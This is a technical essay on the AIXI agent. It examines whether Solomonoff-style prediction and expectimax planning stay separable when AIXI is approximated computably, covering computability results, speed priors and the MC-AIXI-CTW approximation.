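# Whether induction and planning remain separable in computable approximations of AIXI

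## AIXI as a predictor and a planner

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. It specifies how an agent with unlimited computing power would act in an unknown world, assuming only that some computer program could reproduce the world's behaviour. Marcus Hutter defined it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a sequence of data. Sequential decision theory works out the best course of action from given probabilities, which in AIXI come from Solomonoff's theory.

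AIXI is uncomputable, so programs that approximate it replace its predictor and its planner with methods that take less computation. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation, now known as MC-AIXI-CTW, from a restricted sequence predictor and a search that samples possible futures at random. They called the two halves learning and planning, noted that there are many ways to approximate them, and chose one method for each. Whether a designer can still make those choices separately when time, memory and data are limited depends on how the two halves fit together in AIXI's original definition.

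### The cycle of action and percept

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept for every history and next action. A later action cannot change the probability of an earlier percept. The rule has no other restrictions, so the next percept may depend on something that happened a million cycles ago.

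That generality has a drawback. As Hutter points out, a complete history occurs at most once in an agent's lifetime. The agent therefore cannot rely on a table of which action worked in each situation and has to generalise from the past.

### Prediction: the mixture environment

Because the agent does not know which environment it faces, it starts from a model class, a list of candidate environments, and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w<sub>ν</sub>. The weights sum to 1. The mixture environment ξ is the weighted average of the candidates:

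$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

Here x<sub>1:n</sub> stands for the first n percepts and a<sub>1:n</sub> for the first n actions. To predict the next percept, one divides the probability of all n percepts by the probability of the first n − 1. The quotient rearranges into another weighted average, with new weights that depend on the history h:

$$\xi(x_n\mid h\,a_n)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\,\nu(x_n\mid h\,a_n),\qquad w_\nu(h)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<n}\mid a_{<n})}{\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(x_{<n}\mid a_{<n})}$$

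These are the posterior weights, given by Bayes' rule. A candidate gains weight when it assigned the percepts received a higher probability than its rivals did. There is no further learning procedure. Veness and colleagues also prove, in a line of algebra, that a mixture of environments is itself an environment in the sense defined above. Much of the case for separability depends on this result.

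AIXI's candidates are all the programs that a universal Turing machine can run. Solomonoff's prior gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, which is the chance of producing q if fair coin tosses fill the machine's input tape. That chance is 1 in 1,024 for a particular 10-bit program and about 1 in a million for a 20-bit one. Shorter programs get more weight, which gives Occam's razor a numerical form. Because some programs eventually stop producing output, the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than 1, which makes the distribution a semimeasure.

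Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the prior from demands on an agent's behaviour, including indifference between the possible next symbols of a code. Their example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot shows how much the code matters. The carrot gets probability 1/2 if the first bit separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates the two fruits, but 1/3 if each object has its own symbol. Solomonoff's prior likewise depends on the choice of universal machine. The priors from two such machines differ by at most a constant factor, and the effect of this difference on prediction fades as data accumulate. The effect on action may persist, since *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites results showing that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

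The main theorem about ξ as a predictor bounds its total error. Let μ be the true environment and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For any sequence of actions, the expected sum of squared differences between the predictions of ξ and μ over an infinite run is at most K(μ) ln 2. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, this bound is about 693. Because the total is finite, large errors must be rare and eventually stop.

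### Planning: expectimax

Suppose for the moment that the agent has an environment ρ in hand and trusts it. Write V<sup>m</sup>(h) for the largest expected sum of rewards that it can obtain over the next m cycles after history h. The number m is the horizon. Then

$$V^m_\rho(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{x}\rho(x\mid h\,a)\,\bigl[\,r(x)+V^{m-1}_\rho(h\,a\,x)\,\bigr],\qquad V^0_\rho=0$$

where r(x) is the reward contained in percept x. The calculation alternates between maximising over the agent's own actions and averaging over the percepts that might follow, hence the name expectimax. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses chess to explain why the horizon should reach beyond the next reward. If the only reward comes with a win, an agent that looks one move ahead sees the same expected reward, nothing, for nearly every move on the board.

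Expectimax terminates when the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the horizon m is finite and ρ is computable, but it can take a lot of computation. The number of branches is the number of action–percept pairs raised to the power m, so two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 20 produce about a trillion branches.

AIXI is what results when ξ takes the place of ρ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it in just those terms, as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. Written out for cycle t, with every V unfolded, the definition becomes the AIXI equation:

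$$a_t=\underbrace{\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{x_{t+m-1}}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m-1}\bigr]}_{\text{planning}}\;\underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m-1})\,=\,x_1\ldots x_{t+m-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The maxima, the sums over future percepts, the bracketed rewards and the horizon m are the planning part of the equation, while the universal machine U, the programs q and the weights 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> are the prediction part. The agent learns only through the condition under the last sum, which admits only programs that reproduce every percept received so far. The equation omits division by the probability of the past because it is the same for every action and so doesn't affect which action ranks first. Although the programs are deterministic, the equation also covers chance, since Veness and colleagues give a formally equivalent version that averages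 over stochastic environments.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior, although other agents can earn more in individual environments.

### A worked example

Two candidate environments, A and B, each have prior weight 1/2, and the agent has three actions. Action L gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, action R gives 0 in A and 1 in B, and the safe action S gives 0.6 in both. The agent observes only its reward.

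With a horizon of 1, the mixture assigns L a 0.5 probability of yielding a reward of 1, so L has an expected reward of 0.5. The same is true of R. S has an expected reward of 0.6, so the agent takes S.

With a horizon of 2, the agent has to value L together with whatever it would do next. If L pays 1, environment B drops out, A has posterior weight 1, and a second L will pay 1 for certain. If L pays 0, A drops out and R will pay 1 for certain. In both cases the second cycle is worth 1, so L is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. S teaches the agent nothing. After S the weights still stand at 1/2, the best continuation is S again, and the total is 1.2. The agent now takes L. (R ties with it, and Hutter's convention is to break ties by alphabetical order.)

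Before receiving any reward, the agent values L by working out what it would believe after each possible outcome. Under the mixture ξ, a first L yields a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and if it does, a second L yields another with probability 1. A planner that used its current probabilities for the later decision would value L at 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and prefer S at any horizon. Veness and colleagues say the main subtlety in adapting tree search to their agent is that the history on which the percept probabilities depend has to grow as the search moves into the future. This updating during planning also gives rise to AIXI's curiosity. Genewein and colleagues note that exploratory actions become valuable implicitly when the knowledge they bring would raise later rewards, without any bonus for novelty itself.

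### Three senses of "separable"

The equation shows two blocks side by side, and one naturally calls them separable. The word could mean at least three things here. (Hutter himself applies it to something else, classes of environments for which performance bounds are easier to prove.)

Induction and planning are separable in definition when the planner accepts any model. AIXI has this property because expectimax is defined for any environment, and the mixture ξ is itself an environment. The calculation requires only ξ's conditional probabilities, not the fact that ξ is an average or which environments it averages over. In the example above, these probabilities are enough to obtain 1.5 for L without any mention of A or B.

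Separability in guarantees is a stronger condition, which requires that an error bound for the predictor and an error bound for the planner combine into an error bound for the agent. This is already a problem for the ideal agent. In environment A, the agent with a horizon of 1 takes S in every cycle and receives 0.6 as predicted, so it makes no prediction error. Its planner is also exact. Yet it gives up 0.4 per cycle forever, because the rewards that ξ predicts badly are those of actions the agent never takes.

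A longer horizon fixes that case, but not others. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes two environments in which the first action leads irrevocably either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every cycle, or to "hell", with a reward of 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. If the two have equal prior weights, the predictor errs in only one cycle, but the reward of the whole lifetime is at stake. In another of the paper's examples, one action out of N is correct and the others give no reward. Any agent may need N − 1 failures to find the correct action, a number that grows like 2<sup>K(μ)</sup>, while the bound on the predictor's error grows only like K(μ). A cleverer agent would face the same difficulty in both examples, so they don't show a flaw specific to AIXI. They do rule out any general bound on lost reward that depends only on the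 complexity of the environment and the reward a fully informed agent would get.

Hutter's theorem that the predictor ξ converges to the true environment μ holds whatever actions the agent takes, and he calls the actions "pure spectators" in its proof. But the theorem concerns only the percepts that follow the actions actually taken, while a planner compares those actions with the alternatives. Hutter therefore states that convergence of ξ to μ does not guarantee that AIXI's choices converge to the best ones. The proportion of wrong decisions, weighted by how much reward each one loses, does tend to zero if the horizon stays bounded and the predictor's error on untaken actions is never more than a constant multiple of its error on the taken ones. Hutter adds that some relevant environments violate this condition on the errors.

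The third sense, separability in design, is the one that matters to someone building an agent. It means that the best choice of predictor does not depend on the planner, and vice versa. If we score each combination by the reward the agent earns, predictors should rank in the same order with every planner, and planners in the same order with every predictor.

The L/R/S example is small enough to try this out. Take two predictors, the Bayesian mixture and a frozen one that gives L and R an even chance for ever, and two planners, with horizons of 1 and 2. Let each of the four agents act for two cycles, and average its total reward over A and B:

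| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen predictor | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian mixture | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The mixture never does worse than the frozen predictor at either horizon, and the longer horizon never does worse than the shorter with either predictor. But neither improvement helps without the other. If updating the weights took computing time, a designer limited to a horizon of 1 would be right not to update them. So even in this favorable case, the choices of predictor and horizon are independent only if neither improvement takes extra computing time.

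### The argument for choosing the parts independently

Accounts of AIXI tend to treat induction and planning as separate engineering problems. Hutter, Quarel and Catt's (2024) textbook on universal artificial intelligence presents context tree weighting (an efficient way to average over many simple sequence models) for Bayesian updating and Monte Carlo tree search for planning. Genewein and colleagues describe an AIXI "recipe" in which one first trains an increasingly universal predictor and then adds explicit planning. The reasoning behind this practice is mostly implicit, and the version below is a reconstruction that belongs to no single author. The theory of AIXI gives some real support to each of its three premises.

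The *access premise* is that a planner needs only percept probabilities from a predictor. It rests on the expectimax formula, in which the environment appears only as ρ(x | ha), and on the proof that mixtures are environments. This is still a large requirement, because the planner needs a great many of these probabilities, for histories that have not happened and mostly never will, as in the second cycle of the example.

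The *accuracy premise* is that a predictor with lower log loss gives better decisions. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. An even chance gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a correct certainty gives a loss of 0. Log loss is a natural measure here because it is used to bound the error of ξ. The squared error of a mixture is at most its expected excess log loss over the true environment, and that excess is at most −ln w<sub>μ</sub>, where w<sub>μ</sub> is the prior weight of the truth. In the example, a first L has an excess log loss of 0.69 and a squared error of 0.5. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a theorem very close to the premise for tasks in which the agent's output doesn't affect the world, such as forecasting the weather. For any bounded way of scoring the decisions, a forecaster who uses ξ has an average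 excess loss per forecast, compared with one who knows μ, that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n after n forecasts. The accuracy premise extends that result to agents whose actions affect the world, and the heaven-and-hell example poses a problem for this extension.

The *search premise* is that, for any fixed predictor, more search gives better decisions. Given enough time, tree-search methods of the kind that Veness and colleagues adapted produce value estimates that converge to the exact values under the model the search uses, even if that model is poor.

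If the premises all held, the predictor and planner could be designed separately. Under the access premise, a designer can replace either part without changing the other. Under the accuracy premise, the designer would choose a predictor by comparing log losses, without considering the planner. Under the search premise, the designer would choose a planner by how closely it approximates full expectimax with a given amount of computation, without needing to consider the predictor. The designer would still have to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing time between the two parts.

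With exact computation and the ideal mixture, none of this matters in practice. AIXI is scored by its expected reward under ξ and defined as the policy that maximises it, so neither a different predictor nor a different planner could raise the score. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this optimality by construction. With unlimited computation, the designer of the four agents in the table would take the mixture with the longer horizon and never learn whether the two choices were independent. The universal machine and the horizon still have to be chosen, and Hutter regards only the horizon as a significant arbitrary choice. The premises start to matter when a designer has to accept a worse predictor or a shallower search, as every designer must because AIXI is uncomputable.

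## Where AIXI's uncomputability comes from

A calculation is uncomputable if no program can finish it correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. It is intractable if a program can finish it, but only with more time or memory than anyone can supply. AIXI's planning is intractable, but almost all of AIXI's uncomputability comes from its prediction.

### Planning with a computable model

Suppose a program computes every probability in the environment ρ as an exact fraction. Expectimax with a finite horizon and finite sets of actions and percepts then terminates with the exact answer, because the planner only has to add fractions and compare the totals.

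The obstacle is that the number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon. Two actions and four percepts make 8 action–percept pairs, so a horizon of 10 gives 8<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.1 billion paths. A machine that handles a million paths per second would need 18 minutes. With a horizon of 20, it would need about 36,000 years. It would need little memory, because it can follow one path at a time and keep only the running totals.

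Planning requires less computation in some environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, recall that planning takes only polynomial time in a Markov decision process, where the agent sees the full state of its environment. If part of the state is hidden, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. Problems in that class can be solved with polynomial memory, but every known algorithm for the hardest of them can take exponential time.

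Exact fractions matter because they let a program detect ties. Many models give probabilities that a program can calculate only to a requested number of decimal places, and agreement to a million places does not prove that two values are equal. Suppose a safe action always pays 1/2, and a gamble pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, where p depends on some program q. If q halts after k steps, p is 1/2 + 2<sup>−k</sup> when q prints 1 and 1/2 − 2<sup>−k</sup> when it prints 0. If q never halts, p is exactly 1/2.

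We can calculate p to any accuracy by running q for long enough, but no program can choose the better action for every q. If such a chooser existed, we could write a q that runs the chooser on q itself, then prints 0 if the chooser takes the gamble and 1 if it takes the safe action. This q halts, and the chooser's choice is wrong either way.

An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 avoids the difficulty. It runs q for eight steps, and if q is still running, it takes either action, since their values differ by at most 1/512. An agent is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best achievable. For a computable environment and a finite horizon, a program can find an ε-optimal action by calculating the values accurately enough and taking the action with the highest estimate.

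### What a program can calculate about the mixture

If AIXI's mixture ξ replaces ρ, even this approximate calculation is not guaranteed to finish. Solomonoff's prior M is the same mixture without actions. To estimate the probability M assigns to a string x, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> for each program p that prints x. The total approaches the true probability from below. A quantity that can be approximated this way is called *lower semicomputable*.

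There is no matching upper bound. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the next symbol of x one step later, or it may run forever without printing it. No program can determine which for all programs, because that would require solving the halting problem.

A prediction adds a further complication, because it is a conditional probability, a quotient of two such totals:

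$$M(y\mid x)=\frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

The numerator and the denominator both rise, so the quotient can move in either direction. Suppose the current totals are 1/8 for x followed by a 1 and 1/4 for x alone, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 1/2. If another program then prints x and raises the denominator to 1/2, the estimate drops to 1/4. If that program later prints a 1 and raises the numerator to 3/8, the estimate rises to 3/4. The estimates do converge, but nobody can tell from them how close they are to the limit. A quantity that can be approximated in this way is called *limit computable*. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, compare this kind of approximation to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped.

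A short proof due to Tom Sterkenburg shows that no method can compute rising lower bounds that converge to the conditional probabilities. If one could, a program could extend a binary string until the lower bound for one symbol, *a*, reached 1/2, and then append the other symbol, *b*. It would always find such an extension, because after enough repetitions of *a*, the prior assigns a probability close to 1 to another *a*. Repeating the procedure would produce a computable sequence in which *b* keeps appearing with a conditional probability of at most 1/2. This contradicts Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which requires the probability of the symbol that comes next to approach 1 on every computable sequence.

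Choosing an action is uncomputable even though the AIXI equation leaves out the division. An algorithm can only compute rising lower bounds on each action's total, so an action that leads after a million steps can be overtaken later.

### Why no computable predictor can take its place

A diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor does as well as Solomonoff's on all computable sequences. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence whose next symbol is 0 whenever the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n symbols a joint probability of at most 2<sup>−n</sup>. For every computable sequence, Solomonoff's prior keeps the joint probability of the first n symbols above some positive constant as n grows.

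For example, Laplace's rule gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1 after n symbols, of which k were 1s. The first probability is exactly 1/2, and the construction chooses a 1 when there is a tie. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the construction chooses a 0. This makes the counts equal again, so the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. By the twentieth symbol, Laplace's rule has given this alternation a joint probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. Some other, more complicated sequence will defeat a predictor that can recognise alternation.

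Leike and Hutter turn the argument into a proof that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then there is a computable environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle from the agent's first departure onwards. In this environment AIXI receives only zeros, and the probability that ξ assigns to further zeros approaches 1, so the value that AIXI assigns to its own policy falls towards 0. The environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w, because the environment assigns probability 1 to every percept AIXI receives. A departure therefore always has a value of at least w, on a scale where a reward of 1 in every cycle has a value of 1. Once the value of AIXI's policy drops below w, AIXI must depart from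 it, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof also works for an agent that looks only one cycle ahead, if the environment gives a reward of 1 in any cycle in which the agent departs from the assumed policy. Cutting the search to a single step therefore does not make AIXI computable.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, measures how far any single computable predictor must fall behind. His measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the predictor's expected excess log loss over a universal mixture when the data come from that mixture. He approximates each of the predictor's probabilities to within 1/8 and then chooses the symbol that looks less likely, so his construction never has to decide an exact tie. The predictor gives each chosen symbol a probability of at most 5/8. If the resulting sequence has weight w in the mixture, the divergence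 over H symbols is at least

$$w\,H\log_2(8/5)-1\ \text{bits.}$$

With w = 1/1,000, that is about 677 bits after a million symbols, and it grows without limit. Suwandi points out that the result does not exclude predictors designed for a known horizon or for a restricted class of environments. For any fixed H, the mixture's probabilities can be rounded to a finite table of fractions, and some program contains that table. But no general procedure will find the right table for every H with a known error.

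### Leike and Hutter's classification

Uncomputable problems differ in how much extra help they would take to solve. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by the "there is" and "for all" clauses needed to state them. "There is a step at which this program halts" has one clause and belongs to the class Σ<sub>1</sub>. If the program halts, running it long enough will confirm this, but waiting can't confirm that it never halts. "For every input there is a step at which this program halts" has two clauses and belongs to Π<sub>2</sub>.

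The classes Δ<sub>1</sub>, Δ<sub>2</sub>, Δ<sub>3</sub> and so on are levels of computability. Δ<sub>1</sub> contains what is computable, and Δ<sub>2</sub> contains what is limit computable. Δ<sub>3</sub> contains what would be limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts. Δ<sub>2</sub> is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach, so Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be limit computable.

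The table combines the results of their two papers. In each cell, the Δ class is an upper bound. "Hard" marks a lower bound, meaning that someone who knew the agent's choices could use them to answer every question in the class named.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment (AIMU) | Δ<sub>2</sub> | Δ<sub>1</sub> |
| Known semicomputable environment (AINU) | Δ<sub>3</sub>, Π<sub>2</sub>-hard | Δ<sub>2</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard |
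| AIXI, finite lifetime or recursive value | Δ<sub>3</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard | Δ<sub>2</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard |
| AIXI, infinite horizon with iterative value | Δ<sub>4</sub>, Π<sub>2</sub>-hard | Δ<sub>3</sub>, Π<sub>2</sub>-hard |

The recursive and iterative definitions of value differ in how they treat rewards received in a world that later ends.

Leike and Hutter summarize their results as showing that AIXI is not limit computable but that an ε-optimal version is. The ε-optimal result holds for finite lifetimes and for recursive value. They prove the negative result only for the iterative definition of value, which Hutter originally used, and only for a universal machine built for the purpose. With recursive value, they show that exact AIXI is no worse than Δ<sub>3</sub>, but their lower bound is only Σ<sub>1</sub>, so exact AIXI might still be limit computable under that definition.

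For ε-optimal AIXI, the lower bound comes from an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever and another gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts. If the program doesn't halt, the environment produces no further percepts after the second action. Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives this environment enough weight that the two actions always differ in value by at least 1/8. Any agent whose tolerance is 1/9 must therefore choose the better action, so its choice shows whether the program halts. Improving the search could not avoid this, because the agent's uncertainty is about what the environment will do, which is a problem of prediction.

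If the lifetime is fixed, the optimal policy is a finite table, so it is computable whether or not anyone can find it. Leike and Hutter therefore treat the finite-lifetime agent as a function that takes the lifetime as input and must return an optimal policy for each one.

### What maximisation, the horizon and missing probability add

Taking a maximum does not make a problem less computable. The larger of the current guesses for two limit-computable numbers converges to the larger number. Identifying which action attains the maximum is harder. If two actions are tied, the guesses for their values converge to the same number, but which guess is larger can keep changing forever. This is why exact optimality is one level higher than ε-optimality in every row of upper bounds.

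The proof for AINU shows how hard it can be to determine whether two actions tie. Suppose action β leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the i-th of an infinite list of environments, action α leads to the same reward if a given program halts on input i, and otherwise to no further percepts. In a mixture of all these environments, an agent that breaks ties in favor of α chooses α exactly when the program halts on every input, and whether it does is a Π<sub>2</sub> question.

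Leike and Hutter regard such precision as wasted effort, since we seldom mind slightly suboptimal actions. The tolerance ε can even shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent gets older, without raising the level.

An infinite horizon does not make ε-optimal planning harder if the agent discounts future rewards at a computable rate. If each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and ε is 0.01, all rewards after the first 51 cycles together contribute less than half of ε, so the planner can ignore them. For a known computable environment, the remaining calculation is finite. For ξ, the values remain limit computable under the recursive definition because rewards are never negative, so a longer horizon can only raise the expected total.

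Other goals, such as seeking knowledge instead of reward, lack this property. For example, an agent may maximise the entropy of future percepts, which can fall as the horizon grows. For infinite horizons with discounting, Leike and Hutter could show only that ε-optimal versions of knowledge-seeking agents are in Δ<sub>3</sub>. Exploration alone does not require the higher level. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, alternates between following AIXI's policy and gathering information. For suitable discounting, Leike and Hutter give a limit-computable version whose average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment.

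Exact planning over an infinite horizon can be uncomputable even when the model is known. Leike and Hutter cite proofs by Omid Madani and colleagues that the problem is undecidable for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent knows the rules but cannot see the whole state. This fits the classification of AIMU, whose exact version is only known to be limit computable.

The remaining source is missing probability mass, the amount by which ξ's probabilities for the next percept fall short of 1. One can read this shortfall as the probability that the world ends. The iterative definition of value then counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, while the recursive definition counts every reward received. If one action gives a reward of 1 before the world ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01 followed by endless zeros, an iterative agent chooses the second action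 and a recursive agent chooses the first.

The iterative definition requires knowing whether a future continues at every later step, and checking each step may require a search with no known end. This condition, which has the form "for every step there is", raises even the ε-optimal agent to Δ<sub>3</sub>. The same problem arises in prediction without actions. Leike and Hutter show that removing all programs that print only finite strings from Solomonoff's prior leaves a mixture that is no longer limit computable, at least for some universal machines. Rescaling the next-symbol probabilities to sum to 1 preserves limit computability.

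The shortfall can also be read as ignorance about what comes next. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies, under both readings, agents that maximise a general utility function of the whole history. Values that can be written as a Choquet integral, a kind of average that allows for incomplete probabilities, remain lower semicomputable, but values in general need not be. Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In one example, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but waiting one more cycle is always better. No predictor could remove this problem, because it comes from the planner's goal, although AIXI's discounted sum of rewards avoids it.

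Planning contributes to AIXI's uncomputability mainly through exact ties between actions, and through the horizon if the definition of value is badly chosen. An ε-optimal AIXI with recursive value is limit computable, as are the conditional probabilities of ξ. The same planner becomes computable if ξ is replaced with a computable environment, but AIXI remains uncomputable even if its planner looks only one cycle ahead.

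### Three ways to make the predictor computable

The simplest remedy is a smaller model class. Veness and colleagues limit the candidates to prediction suffix trees of a fixed maximum depth, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. Context tree weighting averages over the whole class in time proportional to the logarithm of its size. The diagonal argument still applies to this predictor, but the sequence that defeats it lies outside the class. The same is true of Laplace's rule, an exact Bayesian average over coins of every possible bias. An alternating sequence defeats it, and no coin with a fixed bias predicts alternation.

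A restricted class of sources can still be broad. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a predictor, constructed by Vladimir Vovk, that covers every source whose probabilities a short enough program can compute within a chosen polynomial time limit. The predictor runs in polynomial time, but its designer has to choose the limit in advance, and it may fail on sources that need a larger polynomial.

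Speed priors avoid this choice by keeping all programs and giving slow ones less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior, S<sub>Fast</sub>, in 2002, and Filan and colleagues added a variant called S<sub>Kt</sub>. With t(p, x) for the number of steps that program p takes to print x, and up to a constant factor for S<sub>Fast</sub>, the two are

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

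where the sums run over the programs that print x. Under S<sub>Kt</sub>, doubling a program's running time costs it as much weight as one extra bit of length.

This discount lets us stop the computation with a known bound on the error. The algorithm for S<sub>Fast</sub> works in phases, and phase i runs each program p of up to i bits for 2<sup>i−ℓ(p)</sup> steps. After k phases, all later phases together add at most 2<sup>−k</sup> to the sum. Solomonoff's prior allows no such bound, because a program that takes a trillion years to print x counts as much as one of the same length that prints it instantly.

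The computation can still take a long time to stop. A string of n bits needs roughly 2n phases, which is about 40 million steps for 10 bits and 86 trillion for 20 if we ignore constants and smaller terms. Filan and colleagues show that S<sub>Fast</sub> takes at most exponential time and S<sub>Kt</sub> at most doubly exponential time, and that neither is computable in polynomial time. The proof applies the diagonal argument to polynomial-time programs. If such a program could approximate either prior, a sequence that always continued with the less likely symbol would be computable in polynomial time. Both priors make only on the order of log n errors on sequences of this kind, but the predictor would be wrong at every step of this one, which is a contradiction.

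S<sub>Kt</sub>, the prior that takes more computation, has the better guarantee. For random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, its excess loss over n predictions grows no faster than √(n log n). Filan and colleagues have no comparable result for S<sub>Fast</sub> and suspect that none holds. But S<sub>Fast</sub> takes only polynomial time to predict the next symbol of a sequence that is itself computable in polynomial time, while their bound on the time S<sub>Kt</sub> takes is still exponential.

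That concession helps a forecaster more than a planner. A forecaster needs the probability of the next symbol given the data so far, while a planner needs probabilities for long hypothetical branches, most of which no short program prints. If we extend the proof to a branch of m further bits, the program has to contain those bits, and each one multiplies the time bound by about four. The amount of computation the predictor needs then depends on how far ahead the planner looks.

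Another approach is to average over a random sample of programs. Sampling does not remove the halting problem, since someone still has to decide when to give up on a program that has printed nothing. It also takes a lot of computation, because fair coin tosses produce a particular 40-bit program only about once in a trillion draws.

Di Franco, in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, samples recurrent neural networks instead of ordinary programs. These networks can simulate Turing machines with bounded resources, and they produce an output at every step, so the algorithm never has to wait for one to halt. Because a network must produce its output before the next percept arrives, the method also has an implicit speed prior. Di Franco measures a network's complexity by the number of bits needed to specify its weights precisely enough. The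 algorithm draws its initial sample with a technique for estimating rare events, then reweights the sample by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. He acknowledges that the space to be sampled, and therefore the computation required, grows roughly exponentially with the size of the network. The paper describes the algorithm and leaves experiments to a second part.

His planner also differs from expectimax. The networks predict the agent's own actions along with its percepts. To choose an action, the algorithm samples continuations of this combined sequence, groups them by first action and picks the group with the highest average reward. Changing what the model predicts has therefore also changed what the planner calculates. The planner averages over the later actions that the model predicts, whereas expectimax takes the best action at each step.

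Using a smaller model class or a speed prior leaves the expectimax formula unchanged, although Hutter's time-bounded variant, AIXItl, does not separate the predictor from the planner. Even when the formula is unchanged, the predictor's speed limits how far ahead the planner can search, because the total search time is the number of paths multiplied by the prediction time per path. In the earlier example of two actions and four percepts, with an hour for each decision, a predictor that takes a microsecond per path permits a horizon of 10, while one that takes a millisecond permits a horizon of 7.

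## How MC-AIXI-CTW predicts and plans

MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the form of the AIXI equation but replaces its sum over programs with context tree weighting (CTW) and its full expectimax calculation with a Monte Carlo tree search called ρUCT. Veness and colleagues adapted CTW from data compression and ρUCT from UCT, a search method that had done well in computer Go.

### Histories as strings of bits

CTW predicts binary sequences, so the agent has to encode its history in bits, with a fixed number for each action, observation and reward. In Tiger, a standard test problem, the agent can listen or open one of two doors, which have a tiger behind one and a pot of gold behind the other. An action takes 2 bits, an observation 2 and a reward 7. The rewards are −100 for meeting the tiger, 10 for finding the gold and −1 for listening. Veness and colleagues add a constant to make them non-negative and write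 the results as ordinary binary numbers.

The predictor appends the action bits to the history but doesn't predict them, and it updates its statistics only on percept bits. It therefore supplies the probability of a percept given the history and the next action, which expectimax needs.

### Prediction suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and the number of bits it uses can depend on their values. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) gives an example with three leaves. If the last bit was a 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1. If the last bit was a 0, the probability also depends on the bit before it, and is 0.3 if that bit was a 1 and 0.5 if it was a 0.

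The agent knows neither the shape of the right tree nor the probabilities at its leaves. To estimate a leaf's probability, it counts the bits that have followed that leaf's context and applies the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. After a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

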